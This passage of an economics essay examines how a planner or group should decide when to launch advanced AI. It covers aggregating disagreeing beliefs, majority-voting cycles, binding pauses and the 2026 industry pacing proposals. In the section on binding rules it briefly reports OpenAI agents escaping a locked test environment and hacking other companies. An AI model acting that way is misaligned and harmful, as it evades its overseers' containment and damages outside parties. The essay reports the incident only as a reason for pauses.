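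Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) later proposed a different test in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*. They argue that tastes can't be mistaken but beliefs can, and they count a unanimous preference only if some shared belief would justify it for everyone. The duel fails this test because no shared belief could justify it to both duelists. Lena and Carl's agreement to launch passes, even if the true risk is 30%, because a shared belief that the risk is 1% would justify the launch to both of them. The test excludes bets between people, but it doesn't protect them from a common danger that some of them underestimate.

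### Which probability the planner should use

Averaging fits badly with learning from evidence, a technical drawback that *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2022) mentions in its survey of this debate. Suppose researchers see a warning sign that is four times as likely if the launch would be fatal as if it would be safe. A planner who starts with the average of 15.5% and updates on the sign gets 42%. If Lena and Carl update separately, they get 63% and 4%, which average 34%. The order of averaging and updating shouldn't matter, and it doesn't if the planner takes a geometric average of the odds, as Franz Dietrich proposed in 2021. But that average puts the initial risk at only 6%, so the choice between two reasonable formulas changes the estimate by more than half.

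Any average can also miss what people's opinions reveal when taken together. Mongin describes an urn of black and white balls in which only a few, say 10%, are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back, then estimate the chance that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning none or two. Someone who drew a white ball expects the other person to have drawn a black one, and answers 10%. If both answer 10%, the planner can infer that both drew white balls, so the event they both consider unlikely has occurred. Even agreed probabilities can therefore be a poor guide when people have private information. The published version of Pivato and Tchouante's *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises this problem against the restricted principle, which can bind a planner to a preference that everyone would drop after pooling what they know.

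Forecasters may also be unwilling to give a single probability. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) let each person have a range of plausible probabilities and prefer one policy to another only if it is better throughout that range. In their example, the French government puts the chance of severe warming under a climate policy at 10–50% and the British government puts it at 40–60%. If the planner must respect every unanimous preference of this kind, it can use only the probabilities that both governments find plausible, from 40% to 50%. If the ranges don't overlap, the planner has to ignore somebody's preferences.

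Danan and colleagues therefore also consider a weaker principle, which applies only when people have the same tastes over the outcomes at stake. It lets the planner use any probabilities between 10% and 60%, even if the French range shrinks to 10–30%. For Lena and Carl, it allows probabilities from 1% to 30%. A planner who keeps that whole range can't rank the launch against doing nothing, because the launch is better at one end and worse at the other.

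Spurious agreement can arise even when people share the same range of probabilities. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) describe two politicians who both put the probability of an event between 20% and 80%. Under a proposed reform, the first gains 30 units of utility and the second loses 70 if the event happens, and the first loses 70 and the second gains 30 if it doesn't. Neither can say that the status quo is at least as good for them, because each would expect to gain 10 units at one end of the range. Yet the reform reduces their total utility by 40 whether or not the event happens. A planner bound by their shared hesitation couldn't conclude that the status quo is better. Kurata and Nakamura prove that such a planner can take account of everyone's tastes only if everyone holds the same single belief.

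Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, opens with the question of how to regulate AI when experts disagree, and considers a planner who fears that all of their models may be wrong. The planner imagines an adversary who picks the probabilities p that make a policy look worst, but pays a penalty for straying from the beliefs that the planner finds plausible. A policy's value is

minimum over p of [expected total utility under p + λ × distance from p to the nearest plausible belief]

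where a lower λ means more fear of error. The planner may use any set of beliefs that the weaker principle of Danan and colleagues allows, and picks the set under which its best policy has the highest value. Mudekereza proves that it always ends up with one belief held by one person. Fewer plausible beliefs leave the adversary less room, so a single belief is best, and a planner of this kind regards a mixture of two models as a statistical artefact with less behind it than either model.

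This planner is cautious about policies but hopeful in its choice of belief. If its only options are to launch or not, it will adopt Carl's 1% over Lena's 30%, because a launch looks better at 1% than either option does at 30%. A planner so fearful that it would refuse to launch even at 1% has no reason to prefer either belief. Someone who wanted protection against false optimism about AI would be unlikely to choose this rule. Mudekereza finds that the planner can end up averaging beliefs again if people have different tastes and overlapping ranges of belief, and the planner must respect every unanimous preference that holds throughout those ranges. When the ranges have a suitable shape and meet at exactly one point, that point is a weighted average of people's best guesses.

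Pivato and Tchouante would separate deciding what to believe, which is a question about evidence, from deciding how to weigh people's interests, which is a question of ethics. They apply unanimity only to gambles on events to which everyone gives almost the same probability, such as whether a distant decimal place of tomorrow's temperature will be odd or even. This narrower condition still implies that the planner should add up utilities, but it doesn't constrain the planner's beliefs. For AI, this looks more sensible than deriving the risk of extinction from an average of citizens' opinions. The planner's conclusions would then depend on whose evidence it trusted, which the theorem doesn't determine.

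### Giving more influence to those who predict well

Pivato and Tchouante report that Yves Sprumont still defends full unanimity and accepts that society will no longer maximize expected utility. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show what full unanimity would require of an AI system that acts for several people or countries. They look for efficient policies, meaning that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another, with each party judging by its own beliefs.

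In one example, Alice and Bob will share a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If a robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it is red and Bob the whole cake when it is green, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this bet, although neither cares about the colour. A robot that maximized a fixed weighted sum of their utilities couldn't offer it, because the colour would give it no reason to favour either of them.

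Critch and Russell prove that an efficient agent must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party assigned to what the agent has since observed. Parties that predicted events well therefore gain influence. If all parties have the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's rule.

Suppose such an agent serves Lena and Carl with equal starting weights, and the audit finds a serious flaw. Lena gave this a probability of 30% and Carl gave it 1%, so her weight is now thirty times his. If both then agree that the launch carries a 30% risk, the agent will go ahead, because the joint cutoff has risen from 23.6% to 35.7%. The cutoff rises because Lena, who gained weight for the better forecast, also minds the danger less. Rewarding good forecasts can therefore make an agent more willing to risk extinction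 after bad news.

Extinction also distorts the evidence, because only survivors can observe the outcome. If the agent launches and everyone lives, Lena's share of the weight falls from 50% to 41%, even if her 30% estimate was correct and everyone was lucky. If everyone dies, nobody is left to benefit from her accuracy.

The cake bet has the same structure as the duel. It leaves Alice and Bob with 30 units between them whatever the colour, while splitting the cake would give them 40, and no shared belief would lead both to prefer the bet. A benevolent planner has good reason to refuse it. Critch and Russell are concerned with parties who can walk away, such as two countries deciding whether to share a powerful AI or race to build their own. A bet that both sides like may persuade them to share, and sharing could be worth more than the 10 units the bet wastes. As Critch and Russell acknowledge,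 this works only if the loser still honours the agreement once the facts are known.

### The same chance of death, alone or together

Even when everyone shares the same beliefs, a planner may have reason to override a unanimous preference. Suppose one policy will certainly kill a tenth of the population, chosen at random, while another has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Each person faces a 10% chance of death under either policy, so people who care only about their own survival are indifferent. A planner who thinks the risk of extinction is worse must sometimes override unanimous preferences. If that risk were 9.9%, for example, everyone would prefer the gamble, but the planner might still choose the certain deaths.

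The conflict depends on when the planner assesses people's wellbeing. Before the outcome, everyone has the same prospects under either policy. Afterwards, one policy leaves some people dead and the rest alive, while the other leaves everyone in the same position. The next table compares three planners who count each life as 100 and each death as zero.

| Planner | Certain deaths it considers as bad as a 10% risk of extinction |
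|---|---|
| Adds up utilities | 10% of people |
| Counts extinction as twice as bad as the deaths of everyone alive | 20% of people |
| Dislikes inequality between people after the outcome | 5.1% of people |

The planner in the last row uses Fleurbaey's method, which values an outcome by the equal level of wellbeing that would be just as good. In this example, that level is the square of the average square root of people's utilities. If 5.1% of people die, it is (0.949 × 10)², or about 90, the same value as a 90% chance that everyone has 100.

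The two planners who don't use simple addition can both overrule everyone, but in opposite directions. This can happen when the choice is between a 10% risk of extinction and the certain deaths of some share of people. If that share is 15%, the gamble gives everyone a better chance of survival, yet the planner who dreads extinction picks the certain deaths. If it is 6%, the certain deaths give everyone a better chance of survival, yet the planner who dislikes inequality gambles with extinction.

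Economists call a preference for avoiding large simultaneous losses *catastrophe aversion*. Ralph Keeney defined it formally in 1980 and showed that, when risks are independent, it always conflicts with sharing them equally, as Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018) recount in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. If one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, exactly one dies. Giving each an independent 50% risk is fairer but creates a 25% chance that both die. Bernard and colleagues point out that assuming independence makes the result less relevant to real catastrophes. If a single coin toss decides which of the two dies, for instance, they share the risk equally and can't both die.

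Fleurbaey thinks that catastrophe aversion is attractive mainly because a disaster may prevent later generations from existing, and he would include those generations in the population whose wellbeing the planner assesses. This explains why someone might reject the 10% gamble without giving special weight to large numbers of deaths. It also means that an agreement among existing people does not include everyone affected, though it is disputed whether people who may never exist can count in this way. If existing people also want humanity to continue, they would not be indifferent between the two policies, so the planner may not need to overrule anyone.

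### Paternalism and informed preferences

Fleurbaey defends overruling a unanimous preference against the objection that the planner is claiming to know people's interests better than they do. He argues that preferences formed before the outcome is known are partly formed in ignorance. Suppose a coin toss will give one of two people 4 units of utility and the other nothing, and the alternative is 2 units each. Before the toss, both are indifferent. The planner doesn't know who will win, but it knows that one of them will end up with nothing and would have chosen the equal split if they had known the result. If the planner chooses the split, it follows that person's informed preference instead of an indifference that neither person will still have after the toss.

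Fleurbaey adds an argument about consistency, using an example in which climate change will either harm the tropics and help the far north and south, or do the reverse. Either result would be much worse overall than a stable climate because it would be so unequal. But each person might gain or lose, so their prospects beforehand may be no worse than under a stable climate. A planner who looked only at those prospects would call the change harmless while knowing that it would later call either result a disaster.

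This defence doesn't support overruling people who will all share the same fate. Suppose a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises everyone's utility from 100 to 115. Each person's expected utility rises to 103.5, so everyone approves. A planner who dislikes inequality and adds up the square roots of people's utilities would refuse, because each person's expected contribution to that sum falls from √100 = 10 to 0.9 × √115 ≈ 9.65. Fleurbaey regards this refusal as unjustified paternalism, since the launch creates no inequality and the planner is only being more cautious than the people it serves. Fleurbaey's own planner approves the launch. By this standard, a planner who dislikes extinction could justify a veto only by pointing to harm to someone outside the group that approved.

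Fleurbaey's method can still be paternalistic in another way. Suppose Ann and Bob have 2 units each, and Ann can toss a coin for either 4.2 or 0.2. She would gain on average, and Bob would be unaffected. Under the same square-root formula as before, the planner forbids the toss because it would leave the two unequal and reduce the expected equal level from 2 to 1.93. The planner's decision can depend on how well off Bob is, even if he lived centuries ago. Ignoring the dead avoids this but risks inconsistency over time. Fleurbaey proves that a planner must go back to adding up utilities with fixed weights if they always let a group take a risk that its members all want and share equally, when nobody else is affected. The planner would then have to give up the aversion to inequality that motivated the method.

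Democracy provides a separate reason to respect unanimity. The philosopher John Broome, quoted on a page titled *Pareto principle*, calls that principle "an ill-begotten hybrid" because it links people's preferences to the general good. He would instead link preferences to what should happen, as democracy does, or link each person's good to the general good. On this view, a planner could correctly judge that a unanimously approved launch would be bad for people and still have no right to stop it. Mongin also separates the Pareto principle from the principle that people should govern themselves, and doesn't think spurious agreement is enough to discredit self-government.

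When people disagree about facts, the planner can often share information instead of overruling anyone. In Mongin's urn example, the two people correct their mistake as soon as they hear each other's answers. If the planner has evidence that the risk of a launch is 30%, it can show it to Carl, who will withdraw his approval if he accepts the evidence. If the planner can't convince him, it may still be right, but Carl then has some reason to doubt that it knows better.

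## Deciding by vote, bargain or binding commitment

When people disagree, a planner needs welfare weights, and the choice of weights can decide the outcome. A society could instead agree on a procedure, such as a vote or a negotiation, and accept the result. Neither procedure needs a common scale for comparing people's utilities. They also don't have to produce a collective utility function, so Jackson and Yariv's theorem about planners need not apply, although voting has a related problem.

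### Majorities that go in circles

Suppose three voters with discount factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 must choose a three-year plan for a new AI system. Under plan A, they spend most of this year preparing, run the system at full capacity next year and shut it down in the third year. Under plan B, they run it at part capacity throughout. Under plan C, they launch it now, take it offline next year for repairs and relaunch it the year after. Each plan gives all three voters the same utility as one another in any given year, but they value the plans differently today because they discount future years differently.

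| Plan | Utility in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.7 | Value at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26, 280, 0 | 166 | 222 | 278 |
| B | 59, 160, 100 | 164 | 220 | 284 |
| C | 120, 0, 200 | 170 | 218 | 282 |

The voters with factors of 0.5 and 0.7 prefer A to B, those with 0.7 and 0.9 prefer B to C, and those with 0.5 and 0.9 prefer C to A. Every plan therefore loses to one of the others. If the voters first choose between two plans and then between the winner and the third, the third plan always wins, so the result depends on who sets the agenda.

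The voter with the median discount factor also loses. They like A best, but the most and least patient voters vote together to replace it with C. Moving from A to C adds 94 units this year, takes away 280 next year and adds 200 the year after. The impatient voter wants the early gain, the patient voter wants the late one, and the median voter cares most about the loss in the middle. Similarly, a planner with an average discount factor rejected a policy that both members of the household wanted.

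Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting over streams of consumption always allows such cycles when at least three voters share a utility function, unless a majority of them also share a discount factor. Richard Boylan and Richard McKelvey had noted in 1995 that cycles can arise when people vote on consumption and saving. Jackson and Yariv extend the result to weighted votes and supermajority rules, and conclude that any voting rule that respects unanimity and isn't dictatorial will produce cycles unless the available plans are severely limited.

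A voter with discount factor δ values a change of x this year, y next year and z the year after at x + δy + δ²z. The proof relies on a proposer being able to choose x, y and z to give each of three voters any gain or loss, which is possible when their discount factors all differ. Moving from A to B, for example, is worth −2, −2 and +6 to the three voters, and moving from B to C is worth +6, −2 and −2. For any two voters, a proposer can design an alternative that both prefer to the current plan, unless that plan is already at the limit of what is possible.

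When a decision affects only two years, a voter with discount factor δ values a change at x + δy, where x and y are its effects in the first and second years. This value switches sign at most once as δ rises, so the most and least patient voters can't combine to outvote everyone between them, and the median voter decides.

### Voting on the date alone

Voting only on a launch date can also avoid cycles. In the simplified timing rule based on Bostrom's model, the net benefit of waiting a little longer shrinks as the risk falls, and once it turns negative it stays negative. Each voter therefore has one best date. On either side of that date, they prefer dates closer to it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

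In the earlier example of a launch that doubles the quality of life, Ruth would wait 2.5 years, Tom 5.6, and a third voter with no time preference 9.3. Tom's date would win a majority vote against any earlier date, because he and the third voter prefer it, and against any later date, because he and Ruth prefer it.

The voters won't change their minds as the date approaches, because in this model each of them wants to launch when the risk falls to a certain level, and that level stays the same from year to year. If Tom is still the median voter next year, a new vote will confirm the same date. Majority voting also avoids the household planner's problem of promising a pause and then abandoning it. Anyone who prefers a one-year pause a year in advance still prefers it when the AI is ready, so if the electorate stays the same, a majority that promises the pause will keep it.

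The electorate may change, and it never includes everyone affected. Suppose AI only lengthens lives and nobody discounts the future. A voter with 40 years left to live, roughly the average for the world's population, would choose to launch it after 9.5 years. Children can't vote, so the median voter probably has fewer years left. If that voter had 30, the launch would come after 7.1 years.

Majority voting also ignores how much each voter would gain or lose. In the opening example, launching now instead of in a year gave Ruth 1.3 more units and Tom 4.6 fewer. Two voters like Ruth would outvote Tom even though the total fell by 2 units. But if we multiply each person's total by 1 − δ, the two voters gain 0.54 between them and Tom loses 0.23, so a planner using that scale would agree with the majority. Voting lets people decide without settling which scale is right.

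Preferences over dates may not be single-peaked if progress in safety is uneven. Someone who expects a breakthrough in five years might prefer launching either now or just after the breakthrough to any date in between. Cycles also return if the same vote covers how to divide the income from AI. If three people plan to share 90 units equally, two of them can vote to take 45 each. The third can then offer 60 to one of those two and keep 30, and whoever is left out each time can make a similar offer, without end.

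### Where a vote can beat a planner

Millner and Heal compare voting with a planner whose preferences are time-invariant, so that it returns to the same welfare weights every year. The planner foresees this and takes it into account, but they find that its plans are still inefficient at every date, and that an annual vote can produce better results even by the planner's own standards.

For example, suppose three citizens with log utility own a public fund and decide by majority vote each year how much of it to spend on shared services. Their discount rates are 1%, 2% and 9%. With log utility, each wants to spend a share of the fund roughly equal to their own discount rate, so the vote settles on 2% a year.

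A planner who counts a steady level of wellbeing equally for all three, but controls only the current year's spending, would spend 4%, the average of their rates. If it could fix one rate for every year, it would choose about 1.9%, because patient people's preferences count most in its view of the distant future and it therefore wants later spending to be low. But it can't bind later years, and it knows that the impatient citizen will have full weight again next year. The rate chosen by vote is much closer to the best fixed rate than the planner's 4% is.

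This advantage depends on the welfare weights. If the planner adds up the three citizens' discounted utilities, it spends about 1.9% a year and the best fixed rate is 1.3%, so a vote for 2% makes things slightly worse. Millner and Heal also find that the comparison depends on the weights and the spread of discount rates, but they conclude that voting does better when that spread is realistic.

Their planner could also do better by handing its decisions to a more patient planner. This is one argument for giving AI policy to an agency more patient than the public. But the result concerns a resource that people use up gradually, while a launch happens only once.

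### Bargains that survive second thoughts

A group can also negotiate a plan and allow changes only if everyone agrees. Heal and Millner (2013), in *Discounting under Disagreement*, show that a plan can survive under this rule even though a planner who reconsidered it would want to change it. They call such a plan renegotiation-proof.

In the household's case, the planner who weights both members equally wants to drop the promised pause once the AI is ready. But the patient member values the pause at 12 units and an immediate launch at only 10. If any change needs both members' consent, the patient member refuses and the pause goes ahead.

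The plan has to be efficient when the group adopts it. Because each person's preferences are time-consistent, a change that would benefit everyone later would also have looked better to everyone at the start. An efficient plan rules out such changes, so somebody will object to any later revision.

Efficiency is harder to achieve when members can compensate each other. When the AI is ready, the impatient member gains 2.5 units from giving up the pause and the patient member loses 2. If they can transfer utility, a transfer of 2.2 units would persuade the patient member to agree. But both would also have preferred that deal a year earlier, so the pause without compensation was never efficient. The household has to agree on any transfers when it makes the plan, or the plan may not last.

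Requiring unanimous consent gives great power to whoever benefits from the starting point. In the earlier launch decision, Lena's risk cutoff was 36.4% and Carl's was 1.9%. Carl's cutoff applies if a launch needs everyone's consent, while Lena's applies if anyone may launch unless everyone agrees to forbid it. Companies today can generally launch unless a law or an agreement stops them, which is closer to the second rule. The two starting points could therefore lead to opposite policies even if the negotiations were perfectly fair.

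Unanimity also makes it harder to respond to new evidence. People will consent to a change if the evidence means they would all benefit, but anyone who still benefits from the old plan can refuse or demand large concessions. People who reach adulthood during a long pause will also live under an agreement they had no part in making.

### Planners who foresee their own reversals

A planner with no rule holding it to its plans might at least anticipate that it will break them, but this can make it less cautious. Suppose the household could launch an AI now for 100 units of utility per member, in one year for 152, or in two years for 230.

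| Launch date | Value to impatient member | Value to patient member | Total today | Total in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 100 | 200 | – |
| In one year | 76 | 121.6 | 197.6 | 304 |
| In two years | 57.5 | 147.2 | 204.7 | 299 |

A planner with equal weights wants to wait two years before launching. If it doesn't foresee that it will change its mind, it starts the pause and then launches after one year, the date it initially ranked worst of the three. If it does foresee this, it launches now. Only a planner that can bind itself gets the two-year pause. A government that launches without a pause might therefore want a long pause but not trust itself to complete it.

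Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023), in *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, study a planner who watches a quantity that changes randomly, such as the value of a project, and decides when to stop and collect the payoff. The planner looks for an equilibrium, which is a stopping rule that it will not later want to overturn.

To find one, the planner starts with any list of situations in which it would stop. It then adds every other situation in which stopping at once would be better than waiting until a listed situation arises. It repeats this until there is nothing left to add.

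There can be several equilibria, and stopping immediately in every situation is always one of them, because a planner who expects to stop a moment later anyway gains nothing by waiting. The planner may therefore stop early only because it expects to, even when a more patient rule would also be an equilibrium. Under some conditions, the best equilibrium is the one in which the planner stops in the fewest situations. In other examples, no single equilibrium is best in every situation. Deng and colleagues also let the planner give extra weight to the members who value the plan least, who are the most impatient. In the extreme case, the planner uses the highest discount rate in the group.

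Voters may have trouble keeping to their own plans too. *Collective self-control* (2017), by the economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Leeat Yariv, studies people who know they will be tempted to consume too early and can pay to restrict their later choices. It compares societies in which people vote on these restrictions, on when to consume, on both or on neither. Welfare is highest when they vote on both or on neither. If they vote only on consumption, nobody restricts their later choices. According to an earlier version, *Collective Self Control*, which of the two extremes is better depends on how widely self-control problems vary across the population.

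*Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) describes how politics can undo people's attempts to restrict their own later spending. Voters put savings into assets they can't easily sell, but later want to spend the money. The government responds by borrowing on their behalf. People then rearrange their savings, which creates demand for still more public debt. A safety pause could fail similarly if the voters who approved it could repeal it as soon as they felt its downsides.

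### The pacing proposals of 2026

Proposals to slow AI development in 2026 ranged from building tools for a future slowdown to imposing a compulsory wait. In July, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* on a statement by AI company employees called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the signatories want governments to prepare for a slowdown but aren't calling for one yet. They are asking for the means to commit to a slowdown, with the decision to use them left until later.

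In a September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to agree straight away on a shared framework for pacing their work. Such a bargain faces a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each would gain by carrying on while the others waited. This problem differs from the planner's changes of mind because it would arise even if everyone had the same discount factor.

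A law can solve that problem among the companies it covers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable".

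Anthropic promised to begin with a voluntary 14-day wait. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the same group, the AI Futures Project, and estimates that superintelligence would be delayed by 126 days with a 60-day wait and 37 days with a 14-day one. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

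The value of such a delay depends on how quickly safety research is progressing. In the example with a 50% risk that falls at 10% a year, 126 days would reduce the risk to about 48%. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system. If the delay came during that burst, when the risk falls at 70% a year, it would reduce the risk to 33%. Companies might be able to use that burst under Amodei's proposal, because it restricts work on capabilities but leaves them free to study the new model's safety.

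Differences in patience are unlikely to make a government break such a short promise. The household's planner broke its promise of a one-year pause only if the later launch was worth between 14.6 and 15.4 units. For a 60-day wait, that range shrinks to between 10.68 and 10.77. Competition is a greater threat, and a national law does not restrain companies abroad.

Opponents of a slowdown make this point. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). President Trump has warned that tighter rules could give China an advantage (Open Magazine, *AI’s Brake War*, 2026). The Chinese experts Qi interviewed see both sides of the American debate as attempts to hold China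 back, which suggests that an international bargain could be hard to reach.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei as answering that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement.

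Another objection is that AI companies might shape the rules to benefit themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises a similar suspicion that the companies want to protect their market position and keep out new competitors. A waiting period could still be useful if they have such motives, but the motives would be a reason to be careful about letting companies choose which options the public considers. That choice can determine the result when every option would lose a majority vote to some other option.

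Others think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. Häggström thinks a 14-day wait barely slows development.

A vote between racing ahead, slowing down and pausing may not settle on the middle option, because some people could prefer both extremes to it. Suppose one voter ranks racing first, slowing second and pausing last. Another ranks slowing first, then pausing, then racing. A third thinks an international pause would be safest but that slowing down alone would only give up the lead, and so ranks pausing first, then racing, then slowing. Racing beats slowing by two votes to one, slowing beats pausing by the same margin, and so does pausing against racing. Equally patient voters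 can produce this cycle if they disagree about what a partial slowdown would achieve.

### Binding rules that respond to evidence

The more firmly a rule binds, the less it can respond to what people learn. For example, nobody could have scheduled OpenAI's pause in training its models beforehand. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, Axios reported.

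The household's choice between launching now, in one year or in two shows how much value a rigid commitment can lose. A binding two-year pause was worth 204.7 units in total, and launching now was worth 200. Suppose that, after the first year, researchers might discover that more safety work would achieve nothing, so that launching in the second year would be worth only 152 units to each member instead of 230. If they discover this and the pause continues anyway, the plan is worth 135.3 units in total. A 7% chance of this discovery is enough to make launching now better than a rigid pause.

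A conditional rule does much better. Suppose the household binds itself to launch immediately if researchers make that discovery and otherwise to wait two years. The rule is then worth 197.6 if they make the discovery, and it is better than launching now as long as the chance of the discovery is below about 66%.

Somebody then has to decide whether the condition has been met. The household's planner would be a poor judge, because after one year it wants to launch even if researchers have discovered nothing. It could escape its own commitment by announcing that the AI was safe. A company racing its competitors would have the same temptation. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as a company's employees, and the government to be able to block dangerous training or releases. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputed judgement calls, because the science of assessing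 these risks is still immature.

The proposed law is also easier to tighten than to loosen. An agency could lengthen the waiting period, and Mowshowitz notes that Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. This is sensible if the main danger is that governments and companies will launch too early. An unnecessary 60-day wait does little harm, while bad news about a model could justify a much longer one.

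It does not protect against the opposite failure of postponing a launch endlessly, as the household's planner did when launching brought losses before gains. A rule could guard against this by making every extension expire on a fixed date unless the agency gives new reasons for it. But an expiry date would also give anyone who wanted an early launch a reason to obstruct the agency until the extension expired.

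## What is known about people's preferences and how groups choose

The theorems about planners apply whenever two people differ even slightly in patience. How serious the problem is in practice depends on how much people differ and whether real groups behave like the planners in the proofs. Economists have studied both questions, mostly through choices about money, work and shopping.

### Patience and risk taking around the world

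*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the broadest evidence, which comes from the Global Preference Survey. The survey was part of a worldwide Gallup poll in 2012 and covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries, which together hold about 90% of the world's population.

To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. If someone chose the payment today, the interviewer raised the later payment in the next question, and otherwise lowered it. Five such questions gave a close estimate of how much each person wanted in return for waiting a year. In a similar series of questions, people chose between a sure payment and a 50% chance of a larger one. They also rated their own willingness to wait and to take risks.

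The payments were all hypothetical, but Falk and colleagues chose the questions by testing which ones best predicted behaviour in experiments with real money. The answers also fit people's behaviour outside the survey. Patient people are more likely to save and tend to have more education, while people who like risk are more likely to smoke and to work for themselves.

The table shows regional averages, measured in standard deviations from the world average.

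| Region | Patience | Willingness to take risks |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada and Australia | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Western Europe | 0.49 | −0.11 |
| South and East Asia | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | −0.14 | 0.16 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | −0.16 | 0.34 |
| South America | −0.21 | −0.03 |

These gaps are large, but people within a country differ much more than countries do. Differences between countries account for only 13.5% of the variation in patience and 9.0% of the variation in risk taking. Some of the variation within countries is noise, since the same person may answer differently on another day. Correcting for the noise typical of such questions raises the between-country share for patience to about a quarter. A national government setting its own AI policy would therefore face most of the disagreement about patience that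 a world government would. An international agreement may be much harder to reach than a national one, but differences in average patience are unlikely to be the main reason.

Women are slightly less patient than men on average and clearly less willing to take risks, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. Willingness to take risks falls with age in both rich and poor countries. The estimates imply that a 70-year-old is about half a standard deviation less willing to take risks than a 30-year-old in the same country. Patience peaks in middle age in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and declines steadily with age elsewhere.

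Old people also dislike risk more, which complicates Bostrom's prediction that they should generally want an earlier launch. In Bostrom's model, having few years left matters much more than disliking risk. Someone with ten years left would launch within a month in the earlier example, whereas adding risk aversion delayed the launch by only about two years. If old people opposed a fast launch, their dislike of risk alone would probably not explain it. They might be thinking of their grandchildren or believe the danger is greater.

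Which countries look patient depends partly on the question. Another well-known data set, built from surveys of IBM employees, scores countries on "long-term orientation" and makes Eastern Europe and Asia look considerably more patient than the Global Preference Survey does. Across countries, answers to a question about whether children should learn thrift have almost no correlation with the Global Preference Survey's measure of patience. *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) compares the available data sets and finds broadly similar patterns around the world, with some systematic differences between methods.

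### Experts who agree on a rate

Governments usually take their discount rates from economists, without measuring the public's patience. For *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked over 200 experts what rate to use for public projects whose effects last for generations. Their recommendations ranged from 0% to 10% a year, with a median of 2%. More than three-quarters said they would be comfortable with 2%. Philosophers who later answered the same questions also favoured about 2%.

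This is a social discount rate, which applies to money and not to utility. In the simplest textbook formula, it has two parts:

social discount rate = ρ + γg

Here ρ is the rate of time preference, and g is the yearly growth of consumption. The second part reflects that richer people get less from an extra dollar. The experts disagreed about these components as well as the total. Their most common value for ρ was zero, but the average was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. Their values for γ ran from 0 to 5, with a median of 1.

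Two experts can therefore recommend the same discount rate and reach very different conclusions about AI. Suppose one has a ρ of 0 and a γ of 2, and the other has a ρ of 1% and a γ of 1. If both expect growth of 1% a year, both recommend a rate of 2%. In Jones's launch decision, with AI growth of 10%, a yearly death rate of 1%, no births and no gain in lifespan, the first expert would accept an extinction risk of at most 5.9%, and the second would accept up to 41%. Agreeing on 2% helps them decide whether to build a flood barrier, but does little to settle how much extinction risk to accept.

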